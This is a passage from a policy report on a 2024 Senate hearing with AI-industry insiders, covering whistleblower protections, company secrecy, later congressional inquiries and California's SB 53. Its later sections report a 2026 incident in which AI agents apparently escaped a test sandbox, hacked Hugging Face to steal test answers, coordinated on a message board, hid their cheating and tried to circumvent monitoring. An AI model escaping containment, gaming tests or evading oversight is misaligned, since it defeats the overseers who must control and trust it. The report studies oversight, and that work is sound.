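Mitchell's frankest stories were about nine years old and could not do Microsoft much harm by 2024. In 2015, as a researcher there, she gave her image-description system photographs of a huge explosion at an oil depot, and it commented on how great the scene was. It had learned from photographs that people had mostly described in cheerful terms. She also admitted that she had once kept a secret cluster of eight GPUs, the processors used to train AI, in a nearby closet.

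She was more pointed about Google but used public material. A Google blog post had claimed that the company's PaLM language model could translate between Bengali and English without being trained on matching sentences in the two languages. She doubted this because developers seldom know in detail what their training data contains. Google announced PaLM more than a year after it dismissed her, so she was drawing on her expertise and probably had no inside information.

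At the hearing, she offered one fact as "insider knowledge": much of the data used to train AI comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that collects web pages. She suggested that the government help Common Crawl check the data before release. OpenAI had already named Common Crawl as a source in its 2020 paper on GPT-3. Specialists knew this well, but it may have been new to the senators.

Harris preferred to leave names out of his stories. He said that people in at least two of the largest technology companies compared regulators to a bear chasing a group of runners. The bear eats the slowest, so a company only has to do better on safety than its worst competitor. He also recalled an acquaintance who avoided teams like Civic Integrity because their greatest success was that nothing bad happened, which is hard to show in a performance review. He had also seen lobbyists in California persuade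 legislators to change "shall" to "may" at the last minute, but he did not identify the lobbyists or the bills.

Leaving out names may have protected other people as well as Harris. It also made the stories almost impossible to check, since the senators did not know which two companies to ask about the bear. The point about performance reviews is stronger because Mitchell made it independently, saying that employees are "not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist".

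Harris's attachments contained more inside information than his testimony. He submitted nine public articles and reports along with his quotations from chief executives. One, a New York Times article from late 2023, drew on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers and on internal documents. According to the article, Google's top lawyer told colleagues in December 2022 that AI products would get faster approval through a "green lane". The article also quoted a Microsoft executive telling staff that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things they could fix later.

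Harris thus gave the subcommittee internal details about two companies without revealing any secrets of his own. No senator mentioned the article at the hearing. No one asked him about a particular decision at Meta either, so it is unclear whether a confidentiality agreement would have stopped him from answering.

### Silence for contractual and safety reasons

Mitchell gave the clearest example of a witness withholding information for safety reasons. Blumenthal had raised a Stanford study that found thousands of known images of child sexual abuse in data used to train AI. Mitchell said there were techniques for finding out whether a dataset might have this problem, but "I won't detail them here because of potential malicious actors watching". Someone who wanted to collect the images could misuse a method meant for removing them. Mitchell offered to follow up with Blumenthal privately.

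She also described a legal obstacle unrelated to employers. She said that trying to identify the images can itself break the law, so researchers have to look for images they are not allowed to see.

Unlike Mitchell, Toner held back because of her duty to OpenAI. That duty would still have applied if she had spoken to Blumenthal alone, although the risk to her would have been lower. Mitchell's reason for silence would mostly have disappeared in a private meeting, so she could offer one. Toner did not offer one at the hearing.

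Saunders may have left out the technical details of OpenAI's flaws because disclosing them might have breached his contract, or because they might have helped a thief if OpenAI had not fixed the flaws. He did not say which concerned him. He made no public offer of a private briefing, and nobody asked him for one.

Sometimes the witnesses simply did not know. Harris told the senators that Hugging Face still hosted copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Stanford researchers had linked to the abuse images. Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face, said she had not been aware of this.

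### The exchange on whistleblowing

Late in the hearing, Blumenthal noted that several witnesses had mentioned protection for whistleblowers and invited them to expand. Saunders, who had been through OpenAI's exit process, began with the company's exit agreement. Under oath, he described its ban on criticism, its secrecy and its threat to departing employees' equity. His account matched the documents Vox had published in May.

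Saunders did not say that he had signed the agreement himself, or that OpenAI had since told him it did not intend to enforce it. A senator who had not followed the news could have concluded that the whole threat was still in force, which made the answer slightly unfair to OpenAI. Saunders also did not mention the confidentiality agreement, the restriction that still bound him. No senator asked whether any agreement was limiting his testimony.

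Saunders repeated his request for a point of contact in government, and both he and Toner wanted protection for people who warn about dangers that don't involve breaking the law. Mitchell doubted that whistleblower protections worked even where they applied. In her written statement, she called them "virtually meaningless", as far as she could understand, because a company could so easily disguise retaliation.

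If Toner was right, Congress had to protect reports on more subjects. But if Mitchell was also right, a broader law would still fail many employees unless it made companies prove that they had punished them for something other than reporting. Mitchell also wanted a "government-supported party" to receive disclosures about technology, as the SEC does for finance. That party would have been well suited to run the contact point that Saunders had requested.

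Toner added that the need for these protections "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". This implies that Congress could help whistleblowers without passing a whistleblower law. If it required AI companies to secure their models, for example, failing to do so would be illegal. An employee in California who reported the failure could then use the state's existing statute, which protects employees who report suspected violations.

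Blumenthal then asked about bonuses and promotions. Mitchell said that people who concentrate on safety and ethics advance more slowly, so they are less likely to become leaders who can change the company. This may also make them more likely to take their concerns outside the company. Harris said less about confidentiality than the other witnesses did during the hearing, and he did not speak in the exchange on whistleblowing.

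### What was new to the public

The press treated Saunders as the main source of news. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) quoted his security statement early on. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* also reported the security problems, but its headline was about his AGI forecast, although people outside the companies were making similar forecasts.

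OpenAI's security had already been in the news in July 2024, when The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems and obtained details about its technologies. OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April 2023 but did not alert the FBI (Fortune, 2024). The breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, to warn the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

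OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner the following spring. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the firing, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the Times article. Leike had also listed security among the subjects he thought OpenAI was neglecting. The five senators who wrote to Altman in July had already asked how the company prevented theft of its models.

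The Times had reported that an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messages. Saunders added that there were long periods when hundreds of insiders could have taken the models themselves. His explanation that OpenAI resisted security measures that slowed its researchers also seems to have been new.

Little else in the testimony was new. The press had already covered both of Toner's examples, the reassignment of the preparedness expert and the terms of the exit agreement, and Toner had made the accusation about Altman and the board in May. Harris's story about the bear was new to most people, but it wasn't evidence about a particular company. The hearing did make some of this material more useful to Congress, because staff drafting a bill could now cite sworn testimony instead of newspaper reports.

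### What has happened to the forecasts

Saunders named autonomous cyberattacks as one way AGI could cause a catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a locked-down test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Nobody had ordered the attack, which fell far short of a catastrophe.

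He also warned that future systems might find ways to manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) later wrote to OpenAI to ask about efforts by its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) "to coordinate and circumvent monitoring".

The table gives the other main forecasts and claims about capability.

| Claim in September 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
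|---|---|
| Saunders thought AGI plausible in as little as three years. Toner said that some insiders expected it in one to three years and many in 10 or 20. | The three years end in September 2027, so his forecast is still open. The one-year estimate was wrong by OpenAI's definition of AGI. |
| Saunders saw at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years. | This period has not ended either, and one outcome could not prove a 10% forecast right or wrong. |
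| Saunders said that OpenAI's new system had won a gold medal in programming. | In August 2025, an OpenAI system reached a gold-medal score at the same competition within the normal submission limit. |
| Saunders said that o1 could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. | In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without definite proof that it could help a novice do severe harm. |
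| Saunders said that users could get around the safeguards of every AI system. | In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had done so with every system it had tested, though some newer ones took much more effort. |
| Toner called AI agents "pretty basic" but expected companies to improve them. | They improved quickly, as the attack on Hugging Face demonstrated. |
| Toner wrote that China was far from ready to overtake the United States in AI. | Chinese companies have come much closer, beginning with DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, but American companies still have the strongest models. |
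| Harris expected live deepfakes, personalised election calls and automated sexual extortion. | Part of this has arrived. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were using AI-generated voice messages to impersonate senior US officials. |

### How the senators responded to the limits

Blumenthal and Hawley were considerate towards Toner. Before asking about her time on the board, Blumenthal acknowledged the limits on what she could discuss, and Hawley asked her to answer "to the extent you're able". When she declined to be specific about Altman, Hawley called her reply "very helpful" and moved on to his next question.

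More surprisingly, no senator asked Saunders directly about his security statement. They could have asked when the flaws existed, whether he had reported them, how managers responded and whether OpenAI had fixed them before he left. He might have refused to answer some of these questions, but none required him to explain how to steal a model. The later remark about research velocity came up only because Blumenthal had asked about incentives.

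One explanation is that time was short, and several senators used their five minutes on subjects they were already working on, such as election deepfakes, payment for journalism and online privacy. The hearing's purpose also mattered. The senators' press release had promised to explore "guardrails to protect consumers" and the witnesses' experience in the industry, which suggests that the hearing was meant more to inform legislation than to investigate OpenAI.

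The transcript records no closed session, subpoena or request for company documents. When Mitchell offered to follow up privately, Blumenthal neither accepted nor declined, answering that the issue was not simple but that there was "a need for action". Senators and their staff may have spoken to the witnesses later, and committees do not have to announce such conversations.

Both senators demanded much more detail in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Senator Blumenthal's office sent a letter asking whether METR and Redwood, two outside research groups that had examined the incident, had received unrestricted access to the relevant logs and, if not, why not. Hawley opened an investigation and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios (2026). By then the senators had more evidence, including a report in which the company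 admitted the incident. In 2024 they had one former employee's word, but they could still have asked OpenAI for its access records.

### Questions for the record

Written questions were an obvious way for the senators to follow up on the security statement. If they sent any, neither the questions nor the answers seem to be public, and the official hearing page still had none in August 2026.

By contrast, after a September 2025 hearing on chatbots, the committee posted answers from Matthew Raine, whose teenage son Adam had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

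One senator asked Raine about contract terms that force disputes into private arbitration and treat users' chat logs as proprietary. Raine (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, replied that companies must not be allowed to use "fine print" to hide proof that their products had hurt a child. His answer shows that a witness can use questions for the record to address company secrecy directly. But Raine was a bereaved parent suing OpenAI and did not owe the company an employee's duty of confidentiality.

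Saunders might have given approximate dates for the flaws in written answers, or said whether he had reported them, but his contract would still have applied. The committee might also have published whatever either witness wrote, so Mitchell could not safely have included her methods. A private briefing would have been a better way for both of them to give sensitive details.

### Whether the restraint mattered

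Because the witnesses held back details, Congress may not have received the evidence it needed. Hawley wanted to test what Altman had told the subcommittee, and Toner was probably the only person in the room who knew first-hand what Altman had told the board. Without details from her, Hawley could not tell whether she had a serious case or only a different opinion about how much safety was enough. The senators also could not judge whether OpenAI's models were still easy to steal. Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but his testimony included nothing that would help them check.

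On the other hand, senators arguably do not need to know which server had a flaw to write a law about security. The witnesses' main proposals, including outside audits, transparency rules, liability and whistleblower protection, all rested on general claims about incentives. Some of those claims were fairly well supported. Mitchell from Google and Harris from Facebook had both found that preventing harm did little for a career, and Saunders and Toner both described launch dates that determined how much safety work was done.

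Princeton CITP's account of the hearing supports this more favourable view. Written by someone who has worked on whistleblower protection, it draws practical recommendations for legislation from the hearing and does not complain about missing details. It argues that special protection for AI workers is especially important while regulation lags, because concerning practices might not yet be illegal. That conclusion depends on the state of the law, so it would have been the same if Toner had told Hawley everything.

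General testimony is weaker even for making law, because a company can easily dispute it. OpenAI could have answered Saunders by saying that every large company has some flaws and that it had fixed its own. A senator who doubted the need for regulation would then have had little reason to believe one side over the other, particularly since all four witnesses favoured regulation. Dates and records would have made Saunders's claim harder to dismiss.

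On balance, the testimony was good enough to support a bill but not to establish whether OpenAI had misled its board, the Senate or the public. Confidentiality only partly explains this. The senators did not ask Saunders the obvious follow-up questions, and they could have asked OpenAI directly for records, since it was free to disclose its own secrets.

A request without a subpoena might have achieved little. In 2026, Representative Casar's office published a letter complaining that OpenAI had not given members of Congress the information they had requested about its models' unauthorised actions, including the instructions the company had given the models and what happened to the credentials and data the models took. The subcommittee would probably have needed a subpoena to get comparable records in 2024, and Blumenthal would normally have needed Hawley's agreement to issue one. The two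 senators were unusually well placed to reach that agreement, since they agreed about most things at the hearing.

The witnesses proposed ways for the government to learn company secrets without depending on former employees. Toner recommended licensed auditors who would receive confidential information and check whether a company was telling the truth. Mitchell suggested that government experts could work inside companies under an NDA to look "under the hood" while respecting trade secrets. Such an auditor or expert could have examined OpenAI's access controls while the flaws still existed, and Saunders would not have had to risk a lawsuit to tell the Senate about them.

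## What happened to the companies and the witnesses afterwards

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the testimony, and it is unclear whether Google or Meta did. Over the next two years, OpenAI published its rules on raising concerns, Saunders and Toner took part in a lawsuit against the company, and Congress questioned OpenAI far more closely than the subcommittee had. Most of this had causes other than the testimony, chiefly Musk's lawsuit and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

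### OpenAI's rules on raising concerns

In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on how employees can report problems. AIWI says it was the first leading AI company to do so, and links the decision to the controversy over non-disparagement agreements. The hearing may have added pressure, but the controversy had begun in May, and OpenAI had been telling senators about its hotline and its ban on retaliation since July.

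OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) allows employees to report concerns to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. The company promises to treat reports confidentially "to the extent possible". When it announced the policy, OpenAI added that employees have the right to report to government agencies, and named the SEC, two federal labour agencies and California's attorney general. It did not name Congress, so employees could not tell from the list whether they could accept an invitation from Senator Blumenthal to testify.

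OpenAI later rewrote the policy, with separate sections on AI safety concerns and on reporting outside the company. The separate safety section is useful because an employee may hesitate to report something as misconduct when it is only reckless. AIWI, which had sent OpenAI detailed comments, reported that the new version closed some of the gaps it had found.

Other companies were slower to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) surveyed AI companies. OpenAI listed its policy as public, while Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI said they had private policies. Anthropic has since published one for reporting breaches of its own safety rules. All of these policies are promises to staff that the company can rewrite. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections,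 arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

It is unclear whether the SEC acted on the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements. The agency normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it could have opened and closed one without telling the public.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI repaired the flaws that Saunders described. Because he never identified them, nobody outside the company can check.

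### Saunders and the lawsuit against OpenAI

There is no clear public account of whether any company sued or threatened the four witnesses, or whether OpenAI kept Saunders out of an equity sale. A lawsuit would have left a court record, but the likelier forms of pressure would not, because OpenAI's exit agreement sent most disputes to private arbitration, a lawyer's letter goes only to its recipient, and someone left out of an equity sale may prefer not to discuss it.

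Saunders continued to oppose OpenAI in public. Musk, who helped found the company, had sued it and Altman in 2024, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. In April 2025, Lessig submitted a brief to the court on behalf of twelve former employees, including Saunders. They argued that the nonprofit's control over the business was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had cited that control when recruiting staff. Lessig was acting for Saunders by then, whether or not he had advised him on the Senate testimony.

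Signing such a brief is safer than testifying, because the signatories offer the judge an argument and some background, and normally nobody cross-examines them. Even so, Saunders was taking sides in a lawsuit against a company that could still decide whether he was allowed to sell his equity.

OpenAI used the same lawsuit to demand documents from outside critics. It subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on California's AI safety law and had filed its own brief against OpenAI's restructuring. The subpoena covered his private messages about the law. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Calvin publicly accused the company of intimidation in October 2025. Kwon replied that the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics and that subpoenas are a normal part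 of litigation.

Kwon's explanation may be sincere, since Musk owned a competitor and Encode had chosen to enter the case. But the request for messages about a state bill went well beyond the question of who paid for a brief. Calvin had never worked for OpenAI and owed it no confidentiality, so the company had no contract to use against him, but a subpoena can still take up a lot of a small organisation's time and money.

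### Toner's second sworn account

Lawyers in Musk's case questioned Toner under oath in a deposition in 2025, and the jury watched about an hour of it on video at the trial in Oakland the following spring. She was not a party to the case, so a subpoena probably required her to attend. A witness at a deposition cannot refuse a question merely because the answer is confidential, but the court usually seals parts of the transcript. Hawley had five minutes for questions at the Senate hearing, whereas federal rules normally allow seven hours for a deposition, with questions from lawyers who have read the company's internal documents.

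Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, quoted Toner saying that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". Toner could have told Blumenthal that without any risk. But she also said the methods of OpenAI's deployment safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. In the Senate she had named the safety board as one of the processes she had in mind when she accused Altman of misinforming the directors, but she had not said how well it did its job.

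The jurors also heard Helen Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, speak about the decision to dismiss Altman, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Hawley had pressed Toner on the same subject, and it was the one he learned least about. Musk's lawyers then cited her testimony and that of two former OpenAI executives to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

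The court also heard first-hand evidence about an incident for which Toner had cited press reports in her Senate testimony. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher and another of Lessig's twelve, testified that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India before the deployment safety board had evaluated it.

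The lawyers thus got more from Toner than the senators had, although "slapdash" is a judgement that a bolder former director might have volunteered to Hawley. The lawyers also had an advantage that the subcommittee could have matched by subpoenaing Toner and having its staff ask her many of the same questions in a private interview before the hearing.

The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict decided Musk's claims about the nonprofit, so it does not show whether the jurors believed Toner.

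### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta took her to private arbitration, and the arbitrator issued a preliminary order forbidding her to promote the book or disparage the company. In April, she testified about Meta to another Senate Judiciary subcommittee, chaired by Hawley.

More than a year later, in June 2026, she sued Meta over the order in a federal court in California, arguing that the company had violated her First Amendment rights by using an arbitrator to stop her from disclosing misconduct (Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*). That argument is difficult because the First Amendment generally restrains the government, not private companies. In August she asked the judge to throw out the arbitrator's decision. Meta answered that she had agreed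 to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. It is unclear how the judge ruled.

Meta acted against her because of her book, before she testified, and the order did not stop her from testifying to the Senate. Her case is therefore weak evidence that companies punish testimony. It is much stronger evidence that a large technology company will enforce a non-disparagement clause against a prominent critic, and that the restriction can last well over a year before a court reviews it.

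Saunders had signed a similar clause, and his agreement also required disputes to go to private arbitration, where California's early-dismissal rule does not apply. The main difference was that OpenAI had told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement. Without that message, his greatest risk would probably have come from the interviews he gave before and after the hearing, which the privilege for legislative witnesses would not have covered. Harris criticised Meta openly in 2024. If he had accepted an exit payment on Wynn-Williams's terms, he ran the same risk whenever he repeated his criticism outside the hearing.

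### Congress questions OpenAI again

Members of Congress questioned OpenAI again in the summer of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 August, Casar and 28 other House members sent Altman 23 questions, with answers due in two weeks, and asked him to publish the logs of what the AI agents had done (Casar, 2026). Among other things, they asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company of such an incident; no senator had asked Saunders the equivalent question in 2024.

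Rep. Greg Casar also led 18 members in asking House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies, according to Casar's office in *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026).

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It did not release the logs and largely referred the members to a conference talk, a blog post and reports by outside investigators. Casar (2026) wrote back two days later that this was "insufficient". OpenAI had given the investigators six days of supervised access and limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the agents had first got past the company's internet barrier on 26 May. It had not told the members how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether it had informed law enforcement. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September and sent Anthropic a similar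 complaint about its answers.

OpenAI's reply also left out an apparent answer to the question about warnings. According to The New York Times, two employees had told executives months before the attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives responded that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that House members later cited this account and complained that OpenAI had not mentioned it.

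If the account is accurate, it supports what Saunders had told the subcommittee two years earlier about release dates limiting safety work. It does not confirm his security statement, which was about people stealing models, not models escaping from a test. It does show why Congress needs insiders even when a company answers its letters, since the members had asked the right question but learned about the warnings from a newspaper.

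Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September with seven questions of his own. By then researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website, and he asked how the company had failed to notice them. He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Hawley had similarly tried to find out from Toner whether the people responsible for oversight knew what was happening.

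Two of Blumenthal's points came from people inside OpenAI. He quoted an employee who had told TIME that related incidents "have been happening for a while" internally, and he asked for a complete list. He also cited a public post by Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, to support his statement that the new GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor. Blumenthal could use both statements without either employee testifying. But testimony would have allowed senators to ask follow-up questions, and OpenAI can dismiss a quotation more easily than a sworn statement. Blumenthal asked for answers by 24 September, and it is unclear whether he received any.

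### Insiders who spoke in September and October 2026

On the same day as Blumenthal's letter, news outlets reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had earlier worked at OpenAI, had resigned. He announced it in social media posts that accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Several other current and former employees of the two companies also voiced their fears publicly. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that within days, Altman, Musk and Amodei said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down.

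Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings revived several proposals in Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders urging a vote on their bill for testing advanced AI, but they based their case on the recent attacks by AI agents. The insiders probably had more influence because the attacks had already made their fears look credible. Johnson still indicated that the House would not act before a six-week recess.

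On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents in a different subcommittee, part of the Senate's homeland security committee. One witness was Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. He warned that companies could soon put AI systems in charge of building their own successors. He had left OpenAI more than two years before the attack, so he could not give an insider's account of it.

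Chris Painter, president of METR, which was one of the groups that investigated the incident, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a security test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face. He said the agents also developed ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

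Painter could give the senators the dates and numbers they had lacked in 2024 because OpenAI had let METR see some of its records. METR's role was close to the one Toner had proposed for licensed auditors, but with a serious weakness, because OpenAI decided what METR could examine. Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation to appear, which was easier to refuse than a subpoena would have been.

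Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October under subpoena, a power the council rarely uses. Coxon came voluntarily. Turner gave the most specific account. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. Hassabis passed the material to two policy executives, who according to Turner "never finished evaluating it" before Google signed (Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*).

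None of the four witnesses in September 2024 described a particular decision in such detail, with names. The subpoena may have helped Turner by letting him say that he had to answer. But Kokotajlo was also subpoenaed and spoke mostly about the industry in general, so temperament and recent knowledge probably mattered too. The council heard from staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta at the same hearing, so its members could put an insider's complaint to the company concerned, while Blumenthal's subcommittee had no company representative to ask.

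### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and the three said OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, the other group that had investigated the attack. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*,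 Koch (2026), writing with Turner and another advocate for whistleblowers, pointed out that OpenAI had just agreed to work with independent evaluators.

The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. Disappearing messages make it hard for a company to find out what its staff have shared, and OpenAI had a legitimate interest in knowing. But Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry, so talking to outside investigators was part of his job. Blumenthal had cited his post three weeks before the dismissal, but the timing alone is not evidence that the citation led to the dismissal.

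In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that conduct that had been normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. They worried that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI defended its firing of safety researchers as a response to an alleged "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

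The three researchers had risked more than Saunders in one respect, because they still had jobs to lose. They were also in a weaker legal position than a Senate witness, because section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects reports to the government but not conversations with an outside research group. If Korbak had told Blumenthal's staff what he knew, he would at least have been speaking to a recipient the law covers.

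The dismissals also make it harder to claim that OpenAI's staff had become too frightened to speak since 2024. The few people who signed the Right to Warn letter while working at OpenAI all did so anonymously. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition on slowing the pace of AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much less dangerous than disclosing a particular failure, and an employee who signed could still be afraid to disclose one.

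On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not fire people for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They requested answers by 13 November, and it is unclear whether OpenAI provided them.

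In the first week of December, AI hearings in both houses were about the chipmaker Nvidia and the possible diversion of its chips to China. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expected many more hearings and subpoenas once the Democrats took control of Congress in January.

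## Laws and bills from September 2024 to December 2026

By December 2026, California protected some AI workers who warned about dangers even when no law had been broken. Congress had passed nothing comparable, although one Senate bill would protect almost exactly the kind of statement Saunders made about security.

The witnesses had made two requests that a legislature could turn into law fairly directly. Saunders and Toner wanted protection for people who report dangers as well as illegal acts. Saunders also wanted a clear point of contact in government, and Mitchell wanted a government-supported body to receive disclosures. California has partly granted both requests. In Congress, separate bills address them. The strongest whistleblower bill would protect people who report but creates no new office to receive their reports. The leading House bill would set up a place to send reports without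 protecting the employees who use it.

### SB 1047 and the veto

On the day of the hearing, Governor Gavin Newsom had yet to sign or veto California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and protect the models from theft. It would also have let employees tell the state's attorney general or labor commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", even if the company had broken no law. Critical harm meant disasters such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

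Saunders had already campaigned for the bill. On 22 August 2024, in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that employees would be the first to know if a laboratory did something seriously unsafe. OpenAI opposed the bill and preferred federal rules. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that the federal proposals OpenAI cited did not protect whistleblowers.

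The letter also contains an early, vaguer version of the security statement. It contrasts "a series of other internal security concerns" at OpenAI with the company's claim to have "strict internal security controls", for which it links to Altman's May 2023 testimony to Blumenthal's subcommittee. The senators could therefore have asked Saunders whether Altman had misinformed them about security, as Hawley asked Toner about safety testing.

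SB 1047 would have done little to protect Saunders's security statement. The bill did not name a Senate subcommittee as a recipient. Saunders would also have had to connect the flaws to a critical harm, and GPT-4 was probably not capable enough for him to do so. The bill's security duties would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and outside researchers have estimated that OpenAI used about a fifth of that for GPT-4.

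Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, 12 days after the hearing. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and said this might give the public a false sense of security. He did not criticise the whistleblower section in his veto message, which made that section easier to revive.

### SB 53

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must explain how they secure unreleased model weights.

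A company covered by SB 53 may not punish certain employees for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, either a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report. If she shows that it contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

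SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An employee's expectation that a model will cause 20 deaths would not meet this definition. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill because of this high threshold, but they overlook SB 53's protection for reports of violations, which has no such threshold.

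SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Saunders would probably have qualified because he worked on controlling advanced AI, but an engineer on a product team who found the same security flaw by chance probably would not. SB 1047 had included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, but SB 53 as enacted does not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

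SB 53 also makes an older law more useful, so "illusion" is too strong. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in general when they report suspected violations, and SB 53 added new rules whose violation they can report. If a developer promises in its framework to restrict access to model weights and then does not, a product engineer can report a suspected violation under section 1102.5. Toner had anticipated this effect at the hearing. The criticism is still fair for employees outside safety roles who see a danger that breaks no rule.

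SB 53 allows an employee to report to the attorney general, to certain people inside the company, or to "a federal authority", but neither its list of recipients nor its definitions mention Congress. A Senate subcommittee is a federal authority in the ordinary sense, but a company could argue that the phrase means an agency with power to enforce the law, since it appears next to the attorney general. An employee who was invited to testify and could identify a suspected violation would be safer relying on section 1102.5, which expressly covers testimony at a public body's hearing. SB 53 also does not specify whether it protects former employees, so a claim by Saunders might have failed on that point alone.

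California came closer to meeting the request for a point of contact. The state's Office of Emergency Services must run a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, and share the reports and the company's responses with directors at least every quarter. These reports would give directors a source of information besides what executives chose to tell them, which Toner had depended on when she was on OpenAI's board.

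### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the federal bill on 15 May 2025, with Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Hawley and Schatz as original co-sponsors. Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar had questioned the four witnesses, and Grassley and Schatz had written to Altman in the summer of 2024. Blumenthal was not an original sponsor.

The full text, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), protects reports on three subjects:

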